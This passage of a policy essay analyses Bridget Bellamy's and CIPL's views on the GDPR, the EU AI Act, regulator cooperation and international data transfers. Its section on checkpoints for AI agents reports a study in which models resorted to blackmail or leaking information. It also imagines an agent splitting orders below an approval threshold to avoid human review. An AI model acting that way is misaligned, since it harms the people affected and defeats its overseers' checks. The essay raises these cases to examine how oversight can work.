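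The GDPR already contains most of these rights, but Bellamy's alternative would change the default. Under Article 22, the bank needs one of the exceptions before it lets the model decide. Under her alternative, it could let the model decide without an exception and correct mistakes afterwards. That works well for errors people can see, but each of the 60 minority borrowers in the earlier example would see only their own refusal, which might look reasonable. None of them could tell that the model wrongly refused their group three times as often. Rights to contest decisions therefore can't replace testing the model.

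Parliament largely adopted this approach in the 2025 Act. British companies can now make most automated decisions on any ordinary legal ground except recognised legitimate interests, if they provide the four safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data remain tightly restricted. The regulator, the ICO, says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations using AI agents must consider how people can contest decisions and how staff can "effectively and meaningfully" intervene. It plans a code of practice on the subject.

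The Digital Omnibus would change much less. It would keep the three exceptions but state that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Kennedys reports that the Commission presents this as a clarification of existing case law.

### CIPL's recommendations and the AI Act

The first seven of CIPL's ten recommendations for AI regulation, published in October 2023, cover what the law should require of companies. The AI Act, still a draft at the time, became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter ones on systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other AI unregulated.

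| CIPL's recommendation | The AI Act as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Define outcomes, not methods | Sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards |
| 2. Weigh risks and benefits in context | Lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, with limited exemptions |
| 3. Build on existing law | Adds a new law on top of the GDPR and rules for particular industries |
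| 4. Give people transparency, explanations and redress | Requires some disclosures and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
| 5. Require accountability that companies can demonstrate | Requires documentation, logs and an assessment before sale |
| 6. Reward good practice beyond the minimum | Encourages voluntary codes of conduct |
| 7. Place liability mainly on the party closest to the harm | Gives developers and deployers separate duties, but has no rules on compensation |

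CIPL and the AI Act differ most over how to identify high-risk AI. CIPL would accept at most an illustrative list of risky uses, and a company could show that its own use was not high-risk. CIPL points out that the same simple algorithm can recommend clothes or predict heart attacks, and that a rule covering all analysis of biometric data could catch video-call filters. This is a good argument against regulating by technology, but the AI Act mostly lists uses, and recommending clothes is not one of them.

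The final Act also moved some way towards CIPL's position. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A developer that claims it must record its reasons and register the system. The Commission later proposed dropping the registration requirement, which would make it harder for outsiders to see which companies had exempted themselves.

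Parts of CIPL's critique have academic support. Ebers (2024) faults the Act for its closed risk categories and its lack of a risk-benefit analysis. Kaminski (2026) asks whether the Act is precautionary or an attempt to attract AI business, and examines how it uses product safety law to define high-risk systems.

Weighing the benefits of AI is hard because the result depends on what the AI is compared with. CIPL gives the example of a self-driving car, which a regulator could compare with human drivers or an ideal standard. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers would pass the first test but might fail the second. CIPL does not say which comparison regulators should use.

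The fourth recommendation creates a problem for Bellamy's approach to automated decisions. CIPL says that an organisation may sometimes put accuracy ahead of explanation if it documents the trade-off, as with a medical system that works well but nobody can fully explain. That is reasonable for a diagnosis that doctors can check in other ways. But a person can hardly contest a loan refusal, and an employee can hardly review it, if neither can find out why the model made it.

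The seventh has a loophole. CIPL suggests that if a developer's contract forbids a high-risk use, the risk of misuse should pass to a customer who wilfully breaks the contract. A developer could then pass on that risk by banning every dangerous use in its contracts, even if it knew that some customers would ignore the ban.

Bellamy has rarely commented on the AI Act in her own name. In her 2023 evidence, she praised the draft for allowing greater use of data to make algorithms work properly, though she spoke as if it were already law. She seems to have said little herself about the later amendments, beyond making a general case for simplification in her foreword to CIPL's 2025 proposals.

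In the best-known amendment, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, depending on when standards and other support tools were available (Lewis Silkin, *The EU Digital Omnibus*, 2025). Mukherjee and Meijer reported in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal* (2025) that the Commission also hoped to head off criticism from Big Tech. The Commission put the AI Act changes in a separate proposal from the GDPR changes. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of IAPP slides, gave July 2026 as the expected completion date for the AI Act proposal.

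The delay to the AI Act is awkward for supporters of outcomes-based law. The Act leaves open much of how companies should meet its requirements, and it was postponed partly because they did not yet have detailed standards for complying.

### Checkpoints for AI agents

According to Enzai's summary, Bellamy proposes replacing the constant "human in the loop" for AI agents with checkpoints at which a person reviews high-risk actions. An agent carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. For example, it might find suppliers, compare their quotes and place an order. It would save little time if an employee had to approve every step.

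CIPL describes how staff could set and test limits on what data an AI agent can see and what it can decide before it is launched. Once the agent is in use, risky actions would trigger a human review, and staff would monitor the results and adjust the thresholds. Each agent would have its own digital identity, so the company could trace what it did, and a "kill switch" to stop it at once. A purchasing agent might place orders below £5,000 by itself but need approval for a larger contract or a change to a supplier's bank details.

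To set checkpoints, a company has to know in advance which actions are risky, which is difficult. An agent told to keep a warehouse full might place ten orders of £4,900 instead of waiting for approval of one large order. CIPL accepts that agents can reach a goal in unconventional but technically permissible ways. It cites a study that stress-tested 16 leading models in simulated settings, where they pursued goals in ways their users did not intend, in some cases through blackmail or by leaking sensitive information. But in the same report, CIPL also says that individual agents, unlike humans, "behave in a predictable manner". If that were true, companies would have much less need for checkpoints.

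Human attention is also limited. A manager who receives 300 requests in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each and will probably start approving them unread. SiliconANGLE (2026) doubts that common remedies, such as mandatory delays and approval by several people, solve the problems of human oversight. CIPL admits that too much oversight removes the autonomy that makes agents useful, but it leaves each company to find the right balance.

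HCLTech, Salesforce and Workday, which all sell AI agents, supported the report and appear in its case studies. In February 2026, Bellamy presented its recommendations on a panel with staff from all three companies. The slides, *Agentic AI* (Bellamy, Copping and colleagues, 2026), recommend a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which companies try agents on low-risk tasks before trusting them with more.

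### Precaution and the most capable models

According to Enzai's summary, Bellamy also argues that policymakers must abandon the "precautionary principle" and balance harms against benefits to society. The principle has several versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under a stricter version, developers must prove that a technology is safe before they can use it.

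Bellamy's objection is strong against the stricter version of the precautionary principle, because delay can also do harm. CIPL gives the example of not using AI that could predict disease or prevent fraud. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that precaution leads people to focus on the losses a new risk might cause and give less weight to the benefits they forgo by controlling it. The objection is much weaker against the milder version, because the European Commission already told policymakers in its 2000 guidance to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

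Weighing harms against benefits also requires some idea of how likely the harms are. A bank can measure its model's errors, and if it finds bias it can reopen the applications it refused. But suppose an AI model might help someone create a dangerous pathogen, and experts put the chance anywhere between one in 100 and one in 10,000 a year. The expected harm varies a hundredfold across that range, so the result of the weighing could depend on which expert is consulted. Once the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Waiting a few months before publishing would delay the benefits but keep the option of not releasing it.

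Kuziemski makes a similar case in *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*, arguing that "humanity cannot afford to wait" for evidence of AI's consequences because the harm may be irreversible. Amodio notes that environmental policy treats uncertainty as a reason to act, and contrasts this with the governance of AI. Weighing seems better for harms that people can measure and reverse, and precaution for those they cannot.

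According to GRC World Forums' summary of a 2025 interview, Bellamy accepted that AI has risks but said they should not cause fear or paralysis. She reportedly also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that constraints can encourage innovation, which would undercut one common argument against precaution. The summary may have mixed up the speakers, though, because it describes her as having worked at the ICO, which CIPL's profile of her does not mention.

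Bellamy seems to have said very little publicly about the gravest risks from the most capable models, such as helping to make weapons or escaping human control. CIPL's report on agents comes closest when it discusses misaligned goals and kill switches, but it treats these mainly as problems for businesses that deploy agents. CIPL wants duties to depend on the context in which someone uses AI, not on the technology itself.

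The AI Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whatever their customers use them for. Ebers questions whether this contradicts a risk-based approach. It does if risk depends only on use. But a thief could steal a model, or the model could cause damage during the developer's own tests, before it has any customers whose use a regulator could assess. Rules for these risks have to apply while the developer is building and testing the model.

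## How does Bellamy think regulators and governments should cooperate?

Bellamy wants regulators to spend more time advising companies and to coordinate with one another. She also wants governments to make it easier to send personal data abroad. Under outcomes-based law, a regulator has to judge how well a company protects people. CIPL argues that regulators learn to do this partly by working with companies before anything goes wrong.

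### Engagement and enforcement

Bellamy told the House of Lords European Affairs Committee in April 2024 that European data protection authorities had been under "huge pressure to show their teeth". She thought that engagement and rewards for good practice achieve more than enforcement alone, because "companies absorb the cost of enforcement and do not change anything". CIPL applies the same idea in the ninth of its ten recommendations for AI regulation. Because the technology changes quickly, it wants regulators and companies to share information as products develop and to work out realistic compliance targets together.

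Bellamy recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. For example, if a start-up wanted to train a model to spot sepsis in hospital records, the regulator's staff might notice that the model does not need patients' addresses, and the start-up could remove them before launch. The staff would also learn how such models work. The UK, Norway, Singapore and France had sandboxes by 2023. CIPL wants governments to fund larger ones, give them a clear legal basis and let several regulators run them jointly.

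A sandbox works best if the company admits its problems, which it may not do if it fears a fine. CIPL asks lawmakers to consider that enforcement priorities can discourage companies from taking part. A promise of leniency would attract more companies, but some might then join mainly for the protection. CIPL says that people must remain protected from harm during the tests.

As support for start-ups and small firms, Bellamy pointed to the ICO's innovation service, which answers companies' questions about new uses of data. CIPL also favors rewarding accountable companies, for instance by making good AI governance a condition of public contracts. That could motivate companies that don't expect to be fined more than the promise of a lower fine would, but it might exclude small firms that cannot afford certification.

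Bellamy also wants regulators to be free to choose which complaints to pursue. She said European authorities spend too much time on complaints and breach reports because they cannot prioritise "in the way we are perhaps able to in the UK". The ICO was less satisfied with its position. According to Hansard, John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, told MPs in 2023 that the duty to investigate every complaint took a lot of resources, and his deputy, Paul Arnold, said early advice added far more value. But a regulator that sets small complaints aside should at least record them, because many similar complaints about one bank could reveal a biased lending model.

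### Do fines change what companies do?

Research on pollution suggests that companies respond to fines rather than simply absorbing them. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that an additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills learning that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Fines may work less well in data protection, because regulators can measure water pollution more easily than privacy.

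In 2022 the ICO began a two-year trial in which it mostly issued public reprimands to public bodies instead of fines, though a published reprimand is still a form of enforcement. Its own review in December 2024 reported that government departments had made improvements after reprimands, but that awareness was limited elsewhere in the public sector. The trial is weak evidence about companies because a fine on a hospital, unlike a fine on a company, takes money from patients.

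Bellamy's point holds best for very large companies. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million over its legal grounds for personalised advertising, and Meta switched to a different legal ground. It began asking European users to consent or pay for a version without advertising only in November 2023, after it had lost in court and regulators had banned the practice. Since Meta could afford the fine but could not avoid the ban by paying, regulators should perhaps issue more orders to stop, which is not what Bellamy recommends.

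Engagement and enforcement also depend on each other. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate to heavier penalties if it fails. Companies listen to a regulator's advice partly because they know penalties could follow. CIPL's wording suggests that a breach must be repeated, serious and negligent before a regulator punishes it. Under that standard, a company could leak its customers' medical records once and go unpunished.

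Critics worry that regulators who work closely with companies will come to see things as the companies do, known as regulatory capture. In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of its data protection commissioners, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected. In Britain that November, more than 70 organisations and experts asked MPs to investigate what they called a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. They were responding to its decision not to formally investigate a leak of personal details about Afghans who had asked to move to the UK. Neither case proves capture, but both show why a regulator that follows Bellamy's advice should publish the guidance it gives to companies and have different staff investigate them.

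### Coordination between regulators

An AI system that sets insurance prices could concern a data protection authority, a financial regulator and an equality body, and they might give the insurer conflicting instructions. CIPL's eighth recommendation is to improve existing regulators and help them work together. In most cases CIPL opposes creating a new AI regulator, which it thinks would duplicate the work of existing ones. Instead, it wants a permanent central government body to set broad AI goals and help regulators settle trade-offs, for example between privacy and efficiency.

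CIPL's main example is the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the ICO and the regulators for competition, communications and financial services. When CIPL wrote in 2023, the forum had its own chief executive and staff, and its members published joint guidance and lent each other employees.

Google's plan to block third-party cookies in its Chrome browser shows why such cooperation is useful. Advertisers use these cookies to follow people across websites, so blocking them would have helped privacy. It could also have made advertisers more dependent on Google, which has plenty of data of its own. The competition regulator worked with the ICO and in 2022 accepted binding commitments from Google about how it would make the change. This cooperation spared Google two contradictory orders, but the company later abandoned the plan, so Chrome users did not get the extra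 privacy.

The central body CIPL proposes could threaten regulators' independence if ministers used it to influence individual cases. Their independence also matters for data transfers. Neil Ross of techUK told the Lords that the European Commission had been concerned about the ICO's independence under the DPDI Bill until the government dropped a minister's power to approve the ICO's codes. Edwards had told MPs that the power would not undermine his independence.

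CIPL also says that data protection authorities should enable the responsible use of data as well as protect people's rights. The UK's 2025 Act moved in this direction by requiring the regulator to have regard to innovation and competition. The two aims often fit together, as in the sepsis example. When they conflict, the regulator may be the only one defending the person whose data is used, while the company using it has plenty of money to argue for innovation.

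CIPL's tenth recommendation is that governments make their AI rules work together internationally. It wants a dedicated forum for AI policy and ways for countries to recognise each other's rules and certificates. It takes its precedent from data protection, where governments have argued about this for decades.

### Sending personal data abroad

Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining data adequacy* that an adequacy decision can cover a country, a territory, a sector within a country or an international organisation. The protection there must be "essentially equivalent" to that in EU law. Suppose a Spanish hotel chain wants a company in Brazil to answer its guests' questions. According to Digby, Freitas and Eskudlark in *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*, the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Brazil in January 2026, so the chain can send the booking records without extra safeguards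 for the transfer. It must still follow the rest of the GDPR, for instance by signing a data-processing contract with the Brazilian company.

If the chain chose a company in India, which has no adequacy decision, it would have to do more:

1. **Choose a legal tool.** The usual choice is standard contractual clauses, a text approved by the Commission that commits the recipient to protect the data. About 94% of firms use them where there is no adequacy decision, according to Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform. A large group of companies can instead ask regulators to approve binding corporate rules for transfers within the group.
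2. **Assess the other country.** The chain must check whether local law, especially on government access to data, would stop the recipient from keeping its promises. The EU's Court of Justice made this check necessary in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment.
3. **Add protection if the assessment finds a problem.** The chain could encrypt the records and keep the key in Spain, but then the Indian staff could not read the bookings. If it can find no safeguard that works, it must not send the data under the clauses.
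4. **Look for an exception.** The GDPR allows some transfers without these tools, for example when a guest books a room in Delhi and the hotel there needs their name. This would not cover the routine outsourcing of customer service.

Bellamy called adequacy a "shortcut" that spares companies this work, and said the UK should keep the adequacy decision the EU granted it. Small firms gain the most, because few can assess another country's surveillance laws. Vivienne Artz, who gave evidence to MPs alongside Bellamy in 2023, called the standard clauses "an expensive paperwork exercise" that gives individuals no transparency. Thousands of companies have to write similar assessments of the same countries, which illustrates Bellamy's complaint about prescriptive rules.

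Yet Bellamy thought the adequacy system might be outdated. The EU designed it when few other countries had privacy laws, she said, but by 2024 about 120 countries had them and only 15 had adequacy decisions. The comparison exaggerates the gap if the 120 include the EU's own members, which do not need a decision. Meyers added that the 15 were largely democracies that respect the rule of law, so the number may be small partly because the standard is demanding.

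The number of adequacy decisions has grown slowly since then. European Interest's *The EU and Brazil agree to create the biggest area* lists 16 before Brazil's, including one for the European Patent Organisation, which makes Brazil's the 17th. Kenya evidently still considers adequacy worth seeking and could be next. In 2024, Bellamy mentioned Kenya as a country that wanted a seat at the table on data transfers when she argued for looking beyond adequacy. In November 2026, McGrath and Kassait (2026), in *Joint press statement*, announced progress towards a mutual adequacy arrangement between Kenya and the EU, which would be the first with an African country.

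### The case for Cross-Border Privacy Rules

Bellamy prefers to promote an alternative, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which certify companies instead of countries. Asia-Pacific governments created the system in 2011, and in 2022 the nine governments then taking part set up a forum to extend it worldwide. CIPL's *Global CBPR & Global PRP Systems Playbook* (2026) explains how it works. A company reviews its own privacy practices against a common list of requirements, then an approved certifier, called an accountability agent, checks the review and helps the company fix any gaps. The company must confirm each year that it still complies. If it breaks the rules, a public authority in its country can take action.

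Bellamy told the Lords that under CBPR "accountability and protections flow with data". If a certified Singaporean retailer sends customer records to a supplier in Mexico, the retailer remains responsible for protecting them there. Countries can join without copying the GDPR. Bellamy thought many could not copy it because their economies and legal cultures are different. She wanted CBPR to grow and rise to the level of the GDPR, so that the two could be connected.

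The CBPR system depends heavily on its certifiers. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe, which had become the first CBPR certifier a year earlier, had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks on companies that displayed its privacy seals. The case concerned other seals, but CBPR certifiers are also paid by the companies they check, so they have the same incentive to be lenient.

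Meyers objected that only 74 companies had joined, which left CBPR a long way from competing with the GDPR. He also said that its rules on onward transfers, in which the recipient passes the data to someone else, were "not nearly as stringent" as those under adequacy. Japan belongs to both systems, so the Commission added conditions to its adequacy decision to stop European data from leaving Japan under weaker protection. A Japanese company may therefore have to handle its European customers' records under different rules from those of its other customers. Meyers doubted that the US would keep leading the project, because it had recently withdrawn its support for free data flows at the World Trade Organization.

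Bellamy replied that CBPR had "lots of potential" and growing momentum. She said Japan, South Korea and Singapore were promoting it along with the US, the UK had become an associate, and Germany was observing the discussions. She added that a country could worry about sending data to non-democracies and still support free flows among countries it trusts. Her reply was reasonable on American leadership, but she did not dispute the figure of 74 or answer the point about onward transfers. Her wish to raise CBPR to the GDPR's level suggests that she knew it was weaker.

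Since then, CBPR has improved more than it has expanded. The Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* listed ten full members in November 2025, the original nine plus the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws. The UK was still one of four associates, which have no vote, and British companies cannot get certified at home until it becomes a full member. Bellamy was encouraged that 20 countries came to the forum's London meeting in 2023, while the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum Spring Workshop 2026* (2026) reported attendance by officials from 18 jurisdictions.

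The CBPR requirements, however, are becoming stricter, as Bellamy hoped. The Global CBPR Forum (2025) planned new requirements on sensitive data, children's data and breach notification. According to TechDash, companies that certify or recertify from 1 April 2027 must meet the updated standard.

### Citizens' rights and government access

Baroness Nicholson thought the witnesses were too optimistic. She said that many of the countries they had mentioned did not share the UK's standards on citizens' rights, and that Parliament's job was to protect those rights. If Parliament forgot them in the rush to lead, she said, "that will not be data protection; that will be data dissemination". Bellamy answered that privacy and innovation must go together, and that companies should be accountable for both.

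That answer does not deal with governments' access to data, which Bellamy herself described as the elephant in the room in international negotiations. Meyers pointed out that a contract between two companies cannot stop a state from demanding records, and neither can a CBPR certificate. Bellamy's remedy is the principles on government access to privately held data that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed in 2022. She wants Britain to publish how it follows them. Publication would help, but the principles are not legally binding, and someone whose records a foreign intelligence agency has taken needs a court that can order the agency to delete them.

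Adequacy gives more weight to government access to data than CBPR does, which also makes it less stable. The Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transfers to the US, largely because of American surveillance. The campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that a ruling against the independence of the FTC has major implications for the current arrangement. The ruling may affect CBPR less, because the forum's published criteria require members to have an enforcement authority but do not mention independence. That would be convenient for a company, but probably not for a customer with a complaint against a politically connected firm.

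### Did UK reform put adequacy at risk?

Bellamy told MPs in May 2023 that she did not believe the DPDI Bill would lead the UK to lose its adequacy status. A year later she told the Lords that the Commission would look closely at the Bill's provisions on legitimate interests, research and automated decisions, but that she thought they would pass.

The European Commission (2025) extended the UK's two adequacy decisions, one under the GDPR and one for law enforcement, by six months so it could examine the new Data (Use and Access) Act. In December 2025 it then renewed both until 27 December 2031. Hunton's *European Commission Renews UK Data Adequacy Decisions* reported that the Commission still considered British safeguards essentially equivalent to the EU's.

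Bellamy was right about the outcome, although the Commission assessed a different law. The 2025 Act contains versions of all three provisions she had singled out, so the renewal is fair evidence for her view of them. It is not evidence about the proposals Parliament dropped, such as replacing the data protection officer. Her prediction was also fairly safe, because Edwards and both other witnesses on her 2023 panel made it too.

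A weaker reason she gave MPs was that the EU had approved other countries whose laws were not essentially equivalent to its own. Her examples included Privacy Shield, an earlier arrangement with the US, but the Court of Justice had struck it down in 2020 because it did not provide essentially equivalent protection. The example shows that the Commission can be lenient, but also that its lenient decisions may not survive a legal challenge.

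At the Lords hearing, Bellamy said that losing UK adequacy was "possible but highly improbable", partly because large European companies such as SAP and BNP Paribas would not want it. The chair asked whether that had also been true before the *Schrems* judgment. Bellamy agreed and said that the court "has its own mind".
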